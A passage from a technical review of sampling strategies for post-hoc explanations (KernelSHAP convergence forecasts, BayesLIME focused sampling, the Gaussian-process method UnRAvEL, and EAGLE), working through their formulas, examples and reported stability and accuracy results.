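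They estimate the standard deviations by splitting the run into batches of m perturbations and calculating the Shapley values separately for each batch. The covariance of these values across batches, multiplied by m/n, approximates the covariance for the full run of n perturbations. This requires no extra queries. Unlike BayesSHAP, it also requires no assumption about how misfit varies with the weights, because it directly measures how much the estimates change from one sample to another.

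The forecast then extrapolates from the current precision. If σ_max is the largest standard deviation after n perturbations and R is the gap between the largest and smallest values, the total needed is

$$\hat N=n\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{tR}\right)^2 .$$

If σ_max is 0.01 after 1,000 perturbations and R is 0.4, then t = 0.01 requires 6,250 perturbations in total. This calculation has the same form as the simplified version of perturbations-to-go, but with a relative target instead of an absolute one. Both rely on the variance falling in proportion to 1/n. Covert and Lee prove this for a modified, unbiased version of KernelSHAP. For the standard version, they checked it on three datasets by multiplying the variance by the number of samples, and the product stayed roughly constant.

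They also compared the forecasts with the number of samples actually required, using census data and t = 0.005. The forecasts were too high early in the run and became more accurate as samples accumulated. The early error may arise because the formula uses the largest of several noisy standard deviations. With only ten batches, each variance estimate is typically off by almost half, and the largest is more likely to be an overestimate. Forecasts that are too high make planning somewhat less accurate but don't make the run stop too soon, since the stopping rule is checked again as the run continues.

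If all the features have nearly the same Shapley value, R is close to zero and a run with a relative target may never meet the criterion, even when each value is precise enough for any practical purpose. A user could avoid this by also setting an absolute width at which to stop.

Covert and Lee found that drawing perturbations in pairs could reduce the required number much further. Each perturbation is paired with its complement, which swaps the present and absent features. On four datasets, standard KernelSHAP without pairing needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples to reach the same error. Pairing helps because some misfit, including the part that comes from interactions between two features, is identical for a perturbation and its complement. That misfit raises a coefficient in one half of the pair and lowers it equally in the other, so the two effects cancel.

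Despite this improvement, BayesSHAP's intervals would be about as wide as with independent draws, because pairing leaves the average squared misfit and the expected ZᵀWZ almost unchanged. The perturbations-to-go estimate would then be several times too high for the precision the user wants.

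## Focused sampling: querying where the surrogate is uncertain

Perturbations-to-go treats all perturbations as equally useful. Slack and colleagues also tried to get more out of each query by choosing which perturbations to send to the black box. The idea comes from active learning, the study in machine learning of how to pick the data points most worth labelling. It resembles Moore and Schneider's use of a posterior to choose their next industrial experiment. *How Much Should I Trust You?* (2020), the first version of the paper, called the procedure uncertainty sampling, and the final version renamed it focused sampling.

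### The algorithm

The procedure scores each candidate by its predictive variance, the surrogate's variance for the black box's prediction at a perturbation not yet queried. After n queries, the predicted value for z has a t distribution with n degrees of freedom, centred on φ̂ᵀz, with variance

$$v(z)=(z^{T}Vz+1)\,s^2\cdot\frac{n}{n-2}.$$

The term zᵀVz comes from uncertainty about the coefficients, and the 1 comes from the misfit of a single prediction. A run has six steps:

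1. Draw S seed perturbations at random, query the black box on them and fit the surrogate.
2. Draw a pool of A candidate perturbations at random, without querying any of them.
3. Calculate v(z) for every candidate.
4. Turn these variances into selection probabilities.
5. Draw B candidates with those probabilities and query the black box on them.
6. Refit the surrogate to everything queried so far, and return to step 2 until the intervals are narrow enough or the budget runs out.

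Step 4 uses a softmax, which gives candidate z the probability

$$p(z)=\frac{\exp(v(z)/\tau)}{\sum_{z'}\exp(v(z')/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over the pool. The temperature τ determines how selective the draw is. With a very low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the candidates with the highest variance, and with a very high one, the draw is almost uniform.

The choice of τ matters a lot because the variances differ so little. In the earlier example with 200 seeds, s² was 0.02 and the average weight was 0.5. With 20 features, v(z) is then only about 0.003 higher for a perturbation with half its parts present than for the full input. The 2020 version of the formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to τ = 1, so the half-present perturbation would be just 0.3% more likely than the full input to enter the batch. With τ = 0.001 it would be about 30 times as likely. Slack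 and colleagues reported a clear speed-up in 2020, so their code probably scaled the variances in a way the printed formula omits.

A fixed temperature also makes the rule less selective as the run goes on, since zᵀVz shrinks in proportion to 1/n. After 2,000 queries, the factor of 30 would fall to about 1.4.

The BayesLIME likelihood gives a perturbation an error variance of σ²/π(z), so the 1 in the formula for v(z) should be 1/π(z). Slack and colleagues' derivation instead uses the error variance at weight 1 for every candidate, which is probably better. For a candidate with a weight of 0.25, the corrected term would be 4, whereas zᵀVz is at most about 0.2 in the example. The proximity weight would then dominate the score, and the rule would mostly select the most distant candidates because their predictions are expected to be poor, not because they are informative about the coefficients.

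Drawing the batch at random, rather than taking the B highest scores, reduces the risk of redundant queries. The scores stay fixed until the refit, so the B highest could belong to near copies, each less useful once the black box has been queried at the others. In the example, one query at a perturbation with zᵀVz = 0.21 and a weight of 0.5 lowers zᵀVz to 0.19, and 50 queries there would lower it to 0.03.

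### What the score depends on

Within one batch, s² and n/(n−2) are the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on zᵀVz. As before, V depends on the perturbations queried so far and their weights, but not on the black box's predictions.

The predictions therefore affect the selection only through s², which scales every score equally. If τ is fixed, a larger s² makes the draw more selective but leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. If the user always took the top-scoring candidates from pools drawn in advance, they could list every query before sending any. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, rely on the same property to derive their own rule, EAGLE.

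Focused sampling measures uncertainty on the assumption that the linear surrogate is right, so it finds combinations of features that earlier queries covered poorly rather than places where the black box is nonlinear. Suppose a linear surrogate predicts an image classifier's output well except when the dog's face is missing. Those large errors raise s² equally for all candidates, including those with the face present, so the next batch is no more likely to explore what happens without the face.

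In the two-feature example from the section on BayesLIME, after one query at each of the four combinations, zᵀVz is 0.57 for the original input, which has both features, 0.48 with either feature alone and 0 for the empty input. The original input is therefore the best candidate, even though the user has already queried it and the black box would return 0.9 again. The empty input scores lowest because the surrogate's prediction there doesn't depend on the coefficients, even though that prediction is wrong by 0.2.

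### Perturbations far from the input score higher

The approximation behind perturbations-to-go also shows what kind of perturbation scores highest. Slack and colleagues don't work this out, but it takes one step from the earlier derivation. Under the same assumptions, a candidate with k of the d features present has

$$z^{T}Vz\approx\frac{4}{n\bar\pi}\left(k-\frac{k^2}{d+1}\right).$$

The table gives the bracket for 20 superpixels, along with LIME's proximity weight for a cosine distance and a kernel width of 0.25.

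| Superpixels present | k − k²/21 | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the input itself) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 2.57 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 4.29 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5.24 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.81 | 0.02 |

A candidate with half the image greyed out scores twice as high as one with two superpixels missing, and more than five times as high as the input. But once queried, it counts only about a quarter as much in the fit. The score doesn't account for this because it includes the weights of past perturbations but not the candidate's own. *Select Wisely and Explain* (2021) and Chugh and colleagues later added proximity to the selection rule.

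The preference for perturbations that keep about half the features depends partly on the surrogate having no intercept. If the surrogate has an unpenalised intercept and each feature is kept or dropped by a coin flip, every candidate has the same zᵀVz in a large sample, and focused sampling becomes random sampling. The sampler that Ribeiro and colleagues described instead first chooses how many features to keep. If every number of features is equally likely and the weights are equal, a candidate with ten of 20 features scores about eight times as high as the full input, even with an intercept.

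### How quickly the explanations settled

Slack and colleagues tested focused sampling with BayesLIME on 100 ImageNet photographs, with VGG16 as the black box. They used up to 2,000 perturbations per photograph, in batches of 50, and tracked P(ε=0), their measure of fit. P(ε=0) settled within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling and took more than 1,000 with random sampling. Focused sampling also took less time. In a ten-second run in the 2020 version of the paper, P(ε=0) settled within a few seconds with focused sampling and took close to the full ten with random sampling. Scoring the candidates requires only small matrix products, which take little time compared with a query to VGG16.

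A faster rise in P(ε=0) is weak evidence of better coefficients, though. P(ε=0) is roughly 0.4/s, where s² is mostly the average weighted squared error on the perturbations the user queried. Changing the mix of perturbations can change this average even if the coefficients stay the same.

For example, suppose half the perturbations have 10 superpixels present and half have 18, and the surrogate's typical error is the same for both groups. If focused sampling raises the share with 10 present to three quarters, the average weight falls from 0.61 to 0.43 and P(ε=0) rises by 19%, even though the explanation is no better. If the errors grow quickly enough with distance, the same change would lower P(ε=0).

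The size of the speed-up also suggests that it comes from the mix of perturbations. In a short run, P(ε=0) drifts because of overfitting and the squared coefficients in s². Both effects depend mainly on the number of queries, so choosing better perturbations should not make either fade five times sooner.

### How selective sampling moves the target

When the black box is nonlinear, the target coefficients depend on the sampling rule, because perturbations that are sampled more often have more influence on the fit. The synthetic experiment by Zhang and colleagues is an example. Focused sampling changes the rule during the run, and the refit in step 6 weights the selected perturbations by proximity as usual, without correcting for how they were selected.

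For example, a black box might return 1 if at least 15 of 20 superpixels are present and k/15 if only k are. For a surrogate with an intercept and equal weights, each target coefficient is 0.055 if all numbers of superpixels are equally likely, and 0.067 if the sampler only draws perturbations with between five and 15 superpixels. A focused run would still draw some perturbations outside that range, so its target would lie between the two. Removing any one superpixel from the original image has no effect on the output, so moving towards perturbations with about half the superpixels present takes the explanation further from the black box's behaviour at the input.

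A user could correct for the selection by dividing each candidate's proximity weight by A times its selection probability, which the algorithm already computes. This would approximately restore the original target. However, it gives the largest weights to the perturbations that the rule selects least often, which makes the coefficients noisier and could cancel the gain in efficiency.

Slack and colleagues acknowledged in the 2020 version that prioritising uncertain predictions introduces some bias, and they tested for it in the final version. For the ImageNet photographs, they computed a reference explanation from 10,000 randomly sampled perturbations and measured the L1 distance to it (the sum of the absolute differences between the coefficients). Focused sampling reached a distance of 0.1 after 300 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450. At about 1,000 queries, the distance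 was around 0.06. They concluded that focused sampling is not biased in practice.

This is a better test than P(ε=0) because it measures the coefficients themselves, and it supports a more modest speed-up of about a third. It can also be used to check for bias. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of queries, so a distance of 0.1 at 300 queries should become about 0.055 at 1,000. The reference also has sampling error, about 0.02 if random sampling reached 0.1 at 450 queries. With no bias, the two errors together should give a distance of just under 0.06, which is what Slack and colleagues found.

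Still, the test could miss a small bias, perhaps 0.03 summed over the 20 coefficients, because the results are rounded to two decimals. That bias is unimportant at 1,000 queries, when sampling error is larger. It could matter in runs of 10,000 or 20,000 queries, which are sometimes necessary according to perturbations-to-go, because the intervals keep narrowing around the target implied by the sampling rule, even if that target is biased. Extending the focused runs to 10,000 queries would be a better test, because the distance should fall to about 0.03 without bias and level off at a higher value with it. The reported distances are also averages over 100 photographs, so a large shift in the target for a few of them could go undetected.

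Slack and colleagues ran the distance test on one classifier and one type of data, so the result may not carry over to other black boxes either. How far the target moves depends on how nonlinear the black box is, how selective the temperature makes the sampling, and which kernel the user chose.

The credible intervals rely on random draws to make misfit look like noise, and focused sampling makes the draws less random. Slack and colleagues did not report coverage separately for runs with and without focused sampling, so it is unclear whether their calibration results hold for focused runs.

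### Where the saving could come from

If the random baseline used coin flips, the model cannot explain a saving of a third of the queries. With 20 features, k − k²/21 averages 5.0 for perturbations drawn this way, and its maximum is 5.24. A standard bound from experimental design theory then implies that any other selection would need at least about 95% as many queries to reach the same joint precision, at least in a large sample with equal weights. Slack and colleagues also wrote in 2020 that focused sampling reached the requested certainty with far fewer queries than the perturbations-to-go estimate predicted, which is hard to reconcile with this bound.

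The saving is easier to explain if the baseline first chose how many superpixels to keep, with all numbers equally likely. This sampler spends many queries on almost complete or almost empty images, which provide little information about individual coefficients. With equal weights, each coefficient's posterior variance is about 1.5 times as high as with coin flips. About 300 coin-flip perturbations could therefore replace 450 of these queries, the same ratio as in the distance test. The match could be a coincidence, since the paper's derivation assumes coin flips and the real runs had unequal weights.

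If the saving came from this, a user could get it without scoring or refitting by keeping each superpixel with probability one half from the start. The target would change in the same way, but the sampling rule would be fixed and easy to state, and the user could compute a reference for it with a long run.

### Stability between similar inputs

Slack and colleagues also measured whether similar inputs get similar explanations. They used the local Lipschitz measure, which compares the explanation of an input x with those of nearby inputs x′:

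$$L(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert\hat\phi(x)-\hat\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

Lower values mean greater stability. On average, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were 53% more stable than the original methods, but they used focused sampling. Since BayesLIME has the same coefficients as LIME given the same perturbations and weights, its improvement must come from the choice of perturbations or another setting. In his 2022 talk, Slack listed better stability as a benefit of focused sampling.

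The distance test suggests that focused sampling could account for only part of this result. If focused sampling needs a third fewer queries for the same error, it reduces sampling error by about 18% when the number of queries is the same. Some of L(x) also reflects real differences in how the black box treats the two inputs, which no sampling rule can remove. Running BayesLIME with random sampling on the same inputs would have shown how much focused sampling contributed. A later benchmark by Chugh and colleagues instead measured agreement between repeated runs on one input. It found BayesLIME with focused sampling no more stable than LIME on most tabular datasets.

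## UnRAvEL: a Gaussian process as the local surrogate

Focused sampling can't find the places where a black box is nonlinear, because its scores come from a linear surrogate. In *Locally Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations Using Gaussian Processes*, Saini and Prasad (2021) replaced the linear surrogate with a Gaussian process, a model that can fit a nonlinear black box and is most uncertain far from past queries. They called the method BO-LIME, after Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the highest or lowest value of a function with few queries. In 2022 they revised the paper as *Select Wisely and Explain*, added a new acquisition rule (the score used to choose which perturbation to query next) and renamed the method UnRAvEL.

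### A distribution over functions

BayesLIME's prior covers only linear functions. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions of almost any shape, in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. A covariance function determines how strongly two values are related, and a common choice is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\Big(-\frac12\sum_{j}\frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\Big).$$

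Here σ_f is the typical size of the function's variation, on the scale of the black box's predictions. Each feature has its own length-scale ℓⱼ, which is roughly how far one must move along that feature before the prediction becomes unrelated to the one at the starting point.

After n queries, the predictive variance at a point x is

$$\sigma_n^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_n(x)^{T}K^{-1}k_n(x),$$

where K contains the covariances between the queried points and k_n(x) those between x and each queried point. The closer x is to past queries, the more the second term subtracts. With one feature, σ_f = ℓ = 1 and a single query, the standard deviation is 0 at the queried point, 0.47 half a length-scale away, 0.80 one length-scale away and 0.99 two length-scales away.

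This formula doesn't include the black box's predictions, and neither did the ranking for focused sampling. The predictions still affect where UnRAvEL samples, because it refits the Gaussian process after every query. If they vary quickly along one feature, that feature's length-scale shrinks, the uncertainty along it rises, and UnRAvEL may query there next. But each length-scale applies to the whole neighbourhood, so the process can't capture predictions that curve more on one side of the input than on the other.

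### Why ordinary rules leave the neighbourhood

Bayesian optimisation already has many acquisition rules. The upper confidence bound picks the point with the largest μ(x) + √β·σ(x), where μ is the predicted value, σ is its uncertainty, and β sets how much that uncertainty counts. Pure uncertainty reduction picks the point with the largest σ(x). Neither formula includes the input being explained.

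Saini and Prasad illustrate the problem with the Forrester function, a standard test case for optimisation. UQTestFuns' *One-dimensional (1D) Forrester et al. (2008) Function* defines it as (6x − 2)² sin(12x − 4) for x between 0 and 1, and gives its minimum as −6.02, at x = 0.757. *Select Wisely and Explain* omits the square. Suppose a user wants to explain the prediction at x = 0.2, where the slope is about 9. A rule that searches for the lowest value will end up near x = 0.757, where the slope is zero, and one that searches for the highest will end up near x = 1. Uncertainty reduction spreads its queries over the whole interval.

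BO-LIME uses ordinary rules of this kind and keeps the search local by restricting it to a box that extends only 0.05 standard deviations from the input along each feature. UnRAvEL widens the box to one standard deviation and builds locality into the rule itself.

### The acquisition rule

UnRAvEL starts with the explained input x₀ and its prediction. It then repeatedly queries the point that maximises a score called faithful uncertainty reduction:

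$$x_n=\arg\max_x\;-\Big\lVert x-x_0-\frac{\bar\sigma\varepsilon}{\log n}\Big\rVert+\sigma_n(x).$$

The first term penalises the query's distance from x₀, after shifting x₀ slightly by a random offset, σ̄ε/log n. Here ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the features in the training data. The second term is the process's standard deviation, which rewards points far from earlier queries.

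Because this rule controls locality, UnRAvEL needs no proximity weights or kernel width. Saini and Prasad consider this an advantage, since the kernel width is hard to choose. However, the rule has its own settings, including the size of the search box, the 1/log n schedule and the equal weight of the two terms.

### Adding a distance to a prediction

The equal weight is a problem because the two terms have different units. The first is a distance between inputs, and the second is on the scale of the black box's predictions. Expressing the predictions as percentages instead of probabilities would multiply the second term by 100 and leave the first unchanged.

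The formulas also imply that the second term sometimes has no effect, a case Saini and Prasad don't discuss. The distance penalty grows by 1 for each unit moved away from the shifted centre. With the covariance function above, σ_n(x) can't rise by more than σ_f/ℓ per unit, where ℓ is the shortest length-scale. (For the two most common members of the rougher Matérn family, the limit is 1.3 or 1.7 times as high.) If σ_f is smaller than ℓ, the penalty therefore always grows faster than the uncertainty, and the rule picks exactly the shifted centre, as long as it is inside the search box, regardless of the data the process was fitted to.

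This could easily happen with a classifier. Its predictions lie between 0 and 1, so σ_f is probably well below 1, and Saini and Prasad standardise the features, so a length-scale of 1 or more is plausible. The two predictions they show for Boston house prices are 35.73 and 11.85, in thousands of dollars, so σ_f could be around 10. The uncertainty term would then dominate and push queries towards the edge of the box. Software that rescales the predictions first would change the balance again. Weighting the two terms, or dividing σ_n(x) by σ_f, would at least make the trade-off explicit.

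When the uncertainty term has no effect, the offset determines every query. In the printed formula, ε is a single number, so the offset shifts all features by the same amount. The queries would then lie on one line through the input, and no surrogate could separate the features' effects. The code may instead draw a separate offset for each feature. If so, the rule amounts to random sampling from a normal distribution around the input, much as LIME does with numerical features, except that the spread shrinks during the run.

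### Crowding around the input

With standardised features, the spread of the offset is 0.43 at the tenth query, 0.22 at the hundredth and 0.14 at the thousandth. The uncertainty term also shrinks as the queries fill the neighbourhood. Saini and Prasad describe the result as convergence, with later points coinciding with the explained input. Chugh and colleagues, including Prasad, later criticised the same behaviour as a source of sampling bias.

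For a smooth, deterministic black box, queries close to the input are still useful because they measure the slope there. But the slope that a linear fit estimates changes as the queries move closer to the input. Suppose the black box is f(x) = x³ and the input is 0. Perturbations with the spread of the tenth query give a slope of 0.57, those with the spread of the hundredth give 0.14, and the slope at the input is 0. An UnRAvEL run mixes queries with different spreads, so its neighbourhood depends on when the user stops.

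Crowding does more harm when the black box consists of decision trees, as it did for both of Saini and Prasad's regression datasets. A tree's output is constant between splits, so a small enough step crosses no split and leaves the prediction unchanged, which makes every feature look irrelevant.

### Two ways to read off importances

A Gaussian process has no coefficients, so the importances have to come from somewhere else. Saini and Prasad offer two options.

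The first is automatic relevance determination (ARD), which uses 1/ℓⱼ as the importance of feature j. If the prediction doesn't depend on a feature, its best-fitting length-scale is very large. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, fitted a Gaussian process to 120 observations of a function that depended on only one of two features. The length-scales were 1.7 for the relevant feature and about 140 for the other, so the inverse values were 0.59 and 0.007.

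ARD works well for separating relevant features from irrelevant ones, as in this example, but less well for ranking the relevant ones. Saini and Prasad credit their ARD explainer to *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (Paananen, Piironen and colleagues, 2017), although that paper argues against using inverse length-scales in this way. Paananen and colleagues built a function from eight sine waves, one per feature, with different frequencies but equal variance, so all eight features were equally relevant. With uniformly distributed inputs, ARD gave half of them an importance close to zero, because it overrates features with strongly curved effects. A local explanation could therefore rank a feature with a steep, straight effect below one with a smaller but more curved effect.

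Paananen and colleagues also point out that the data determine the ratios of the length-scales to σ_f well, but not the length-scales themselves. Under the covariance function above, the slope along feature j has a prior standard deviation of σ_f/ℓⱼ. Doubling σ_f and every length-scale leaves this unchanged, so predictions over a small neighbourhood stay similar, but every importance is halved. Inverse length-scales are also always positive, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

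The second option, UnRAvEL-LIME, uses the Gaussian process only to choose the perturbations and then fits a sparse linear model to them. The linear model's coefficients have signs, like LIME's.

### Uncertainty about the prediction or about the importance

Neither option gives a credible interval for a feature's importance. UnRAvEL estimates the length-scales by maximising the probability of the observed predictions, which produces one number per feature. A fully Bayesian version would sample the length-scales and obtain a distribution for each, but this would take much more computation. For UnRAvEL-LIME, Saini and Prasad plot how the coefficients vary over repeated runs on two people from the Adult census data, and the spread is narrower than LIME's. That spread measures variation between runs, so a user would have to repeat the run to see it.

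In the 2021 version, Saini and Prasad listed confidence intervals around the explanations as an advantage of Gaussian processes. But σ_n(x) describes uncertainty about the black box's prediction at x. UnRAvEL starts with the black box's output at the explained input, so this uncertainty is zero there before anything is known about any feature's importance.

The process could provide a more useful interval for the slope, because its slope at a point also has a normal distribution with an exact formula. In the earlier example with one feature and σ_f = ℓ = 1, the standard deviation of the slope at the input is 1 after the first query. A second query reduces it to 0.65 if it is one length-scale away, or to 0.14 if it is at a distance of 0.2. The standard deviation of the prediction at the input is zero in every case. An interval for the slope would have a clear interpretation as a range for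 the feature's local effect, but only if the black box is smooth and the covariance function suits it.

With a linear covariance function, the Gaussian process becomes Bayesian linear regression, and σ_n²(x) is the same kind of quantity as zᵀVz in focused sampling. This version, UnRAvEL-L, does have a posterior for each coefficient. Saini and Prasad compare it with BayLIME but report only its stability, so its coverage is unknown.

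### The stability test

Saini and Prasad used five tabular datasets. The black boxes were support vector classifiers for the three classification tasks and ensembles of randomised trees for the two regression tasks. They chose 10 inputs from each dataset and explained each one 50 times, with 100 perturbations per run. For every pair of runs, they calculated the Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index used in the S-LIME tests) between the two sets of top-five features. The distance is 0.33 when two runs share four of the five features and 0.75 when they share two.

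The last column isn't from the paper. It contains the average distance if each run picked five features at random.

| Dataset | Features | LIME | BayLIME | UnRAvEL-L | UnRAvEL | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | 22 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.499 | 0.146 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.826 | 0.824 | 0.655 | 0.295 | 0.90 |
| Adult income | 14 | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.402 | 0.288 | 0.77 |
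| Boston house prices | 13 | 0.664 | 0.668 | 0.462 | 0.539 | 0.75 |
| Body fat | 14 | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.503 | 0.701 | 0.77 |

Taken at face value, the results show that UnRAvEL is by far the most stable method on the three classification datasets. UnRAvEL-L is the most stable on the two regression datasets, and UnRAvEL is slightly less stable than LIME on body fat. This split might be expected if the uncertainty term only matters when the predictions have a large scale. But the two groups also use different types of black box, so the table doesn't establish the cause.

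A more basic problem is that the 2022 table may contain Jaccard similarities instead of distances. LIME's listed distances are close to random on several datasets, which is surprisingly bad even for 100 perturbations. On Adult, UnRAvEL's listed distance of 0.288 corresponds to a similarity of 0.712, but Chugh and colleagues later measured a similarity of only 0.276. The two papers would agree much better if the table's values were similarities, but UnRAvEL would then be the least stable method on all three classification datasets. The definition in *Select Wisely and Explain* doesn't resolve this, because it gives a distance of zero both for identical sets and for sets with nothing in common. This is only a suspicion, since the later test used other black boxes and 500 queries, but rerunning the published code could settle it.

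Even a correct table would measure only agreement between runs, and crowding alone can produce agreement because runs that query nearly the same points tend to give similar results. Saini and Prasad made a limited check of accuracy in the 2021 version, using one input from the Boston data and one from the breast cancer data. They treated LIME's explanation with 5,000 perturbations as the correct answer. With 50 queries each, BO-LIME picked out features closer to that answer than LIME did, though they judged this from bar charts.

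### The ImageNet illustration

*Select Wisely and Explain* also applies UnRAvEL to four ImageNet photographs (a Samoyed dog, an accordion, an electric guitar and a bullet train), with the image classifier ResNet-18 as the black box. Saini and Prasad cut each photograph into 50 segments and let each feature vary continuously, so a segment could be partly present. They then compared UnRAvEL's heatmaps after 100 queries with those from Grad-CAM and from LIME with 100 and 10,000 perturbations.

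They concluded that UnRAvEL's maps were consistent with LIME's at 10,000 perturbations, which would mean UnRAvEL needs a hundredth as many predictions. But they compared the maps by eye and reported no measure of agreement. Fitting 50 length-scales to 100 predictions could also make the maps depend heavily on chance, and repeated runs on the same photograph would have shown how much they vary.

UnRAvEL uses fewer queries but isn't necessarily faster, because it has to refit the Gaussian process and search for the next point after every query. On the COMPAS data, Chugh and colleagues measured about 73 seconds for an explanation with 100 queries, compared with 0.04 seconds for LIME. If 100 well-chosen queries could replace 5,000 random ones, UnRAvEL would save time only when each query takes more than about 15 milliseconds. Most tabular models are faster than that, but UnRAvEL could still be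 useful for a large model behind a slow or paid interface.

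## EAGLE: choosing perturbations by expected information gain

In March 2026, Chugh and colleagues proposed EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), which keeps BayesLIME's linear surrogate and queries the perturbations that should most reduce uncertainty about its coefficients. Its selection rule multiplies each candidate's proximity weight by the candidate's uncertainty. Focused sampling does not account for a candidate's distance from the input, and UnRAvEL adds that distance to an uncertainty measured in different units.

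### From entropy to a selection rule

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the entropy is ½ log|Σ| plus a constant. The determinant |Σ| grows with the volume of the region where the coefficients probably lie. The expected information gain of a query is the entropy of the coefficients before the query minus their expected entropy after it.

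A query at z adds π(z)zzᵀ to V⁻¹. This is called a rank-one update because it adds information along a single direction. A standard result, the matrix determinant lemma, gives its effect on the determinant:

$$\left|V^{-1}+\pi(z)zz^{T}\right|=\left|V^{-1}\right|\left(1+\pi(z)\,z^{T}Vz\right).$$

If V⁺ is the new value of V, the expected information gain is therefore

$$\tfrac12\log|V|-\tfrac12\log|V^{+}|=\tfrac12\log\left(1+\pi(z)\,z^{T}Vz\right).$$

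The logarithm doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the best one has the highest π(z)zᵀVz.

Chugh and colleagues' proof assumes that the new covariance is independent of the black box's output, which is strictly true only if σ² is known. BayesLIME estimates σ², so an output far from the surrogate's prediction widens the posterior. The rule still holds because, under the model, the output's expected effect on the estimate of σ² is the same for every candidate.

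EAGLE adds a proximity weight to a much older rule. *cvxoptdes* (2026), a paper on experiment-planning software, notes that maximising expected information gain in Bayesian linear regression is the same as D-optimal design, which chooses measurements to minimise the determinant of the covariance. The weight follows from BayesLIME's likelihood, where the error variance is σ²/π(z), so a perturbation close to the input has a smaller error variance and is more informative about the coefficients.

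### What the weight changes

In the earlier example with 20 superpixels, zᵀVz was proportional to 5.24 for a perturbation with ten superpixels present and 2.57 for one with 18. If their weights are 0.3 and 0.9, EAGLE's scores are 1.57 and 2.31, so the perturbation with 18 superpixels, which is closer to the input, now ranks higher. With LIME's image weights at a kernel width of 0.25, the score is highest when 15 superpixels are present.

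Suppose the features are numerical and measured from the input, and the surrogate is equally uncertain in all directions. The score at a distance r from the input is then proportional to r² exp(−r²/ℓ²), which is highest at r = ℓ. LIME uses the kernel width ℓ only to reduce the influence of distant perturbations, but in EAGLE it is also the distance at which perturbations score highest. Chugh and colleagues set it to 0.75√d. Perturbations drawn from a standard normal distribution are typically about √d from the input, so the highest-scoring distance is about a quarter shorter.

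The weight can also lead to wasted queries. Take the two-feature example from the section on BayesLIME, after one query at each of the four combinations. EAGLE's score is then 0.57 for the original input, 0.24 for either feature alone and 0 for the empty input. If EAGLE chose one query at a time, it would query the original input four more times, getting the same answer each time, before trying anything else.

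### The algorithm

Chugh and colleagues start with 10 random seeds and fit the surrogate. They then draw a pool of 1,000 random candidates, query the black box on the 10 with the highest scores, refit and repeat until they have used 500 queries. Focused sampling follows the same loop but draws its batch at random, with probabilities that depend on a temperature, a parameter EAGLE does not have.

However, the derivation applies to one query at a time, and without focused sampling's random draw, the top 10 may include near copies of one another. On their project page, Chugh, Prasad and Shah, in *EAGLE*, suggest batches that account for this redundancy as future work. A simple fix is available because V doesn't depend on the predictions. After each pick, the algorithm can update

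$$V^{+}=V-\frac{\pi(z)\,Vzz^{T}V}{1+\pi(z)\,z^{T}Vz}$$

and rescore the pool before sending anything to the black box. This takes a few more matrix products per batch and no extra queries.

### What the bounds guarantee

Chugh and colleagues prove two bounds. For the first, they assume that every perturbation has a length of at most 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and that no weight exceeds 1. The scores of t successive queries then add up to at most 2d log(1 + t/d). The same proof limits the total information gain to

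$$\frac d2\log\left(1+\frac td\right).$$

With 20 features, this limit is 17.9 after 100 queries and 32.6 after 500, so five times as many queries raise it by only about 80%.

The proof doesn't use EAGLE's selection rule, so the limit also applies to random sampling. *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2022) gives a standard version of the first inequality that covers any sequence of vectors of limited length. The bound therefore shows that returns diminish, but it doesn't show that EAGLE gains information faster than other methods.

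The length assumption doesn't fit images, because a perturbation with ten superpixels present has a length of √10, or about 3.2. Allowing lengths up to √20 raises the limit on information gained after 500 queries from 32.6 to 62, but the limit still grows in proportion to d log t.

The other bound concerns accuracy. To bring the fitted coefficients within a total distance ν of the true ones with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to use a number of queries of the order

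$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa\nu^2}.$$

Here κ is the rate at which information accumulates in the direction the queries cover worst. Chugh and colleagues assume κ is positive but don't prove that their rule ensures it.

The EAGLE paper describes the required number of queries as growing linearly with d, which conflicts with its assumption that every perturbation has a length of at most 1. Under that assumption, each query adds at most 1 unit of information, shared among d directions. κ therefore can't exceed 1/d, so the number of queries grows at least as fast as d². According to the project page, a model with 20 features needs a budget that scales with 20 and "not 20²".

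The proof of this bound doesn't need the length assumption, and growth can be linear without it. If each superpixel is present with probability one half and the weights are unrelated to which ones are present, κ is about a quarter of the average weight, regardless of the number of features. Suppose there are 20 superpixels, the average weight is 0.5, the error variance is 0.02 and the true coefficients have a total length of 0.5. For ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the full formula gives about 1,580 queries. Judging by the posterior variance, around 300 would bring the typical error down to 0.1.

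The published EAGLE algorithm stops at a fixed budget, although the project page also claims that EAGLE "tells us exactly when to stop querying". The formula requires the length of the true coefficient vector, which the user doesn't know.

### When the black box isn't linear

The accuracy bound also assumes that the black box is a linear function plus normally distributed noise. If a deterministic black box were linear, d suitable queries would determine its coefficients exactly, so 500 would be unnecessary. The difficulty in practice is that a linear model doesn't fit the black box exactly, and the bound doesn't account for this misfit.

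*Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, an early paper on such rules, warns that they depend on the model being correct, which "may prove to be their main weakness". *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the unweighted rule by fitting polynomials to simulated data from a quadratic function. When the fitted model was a straight line, the selected data gave biased estimates. The bias grew as the model became more wrong and shrank when the model assumed more noise.

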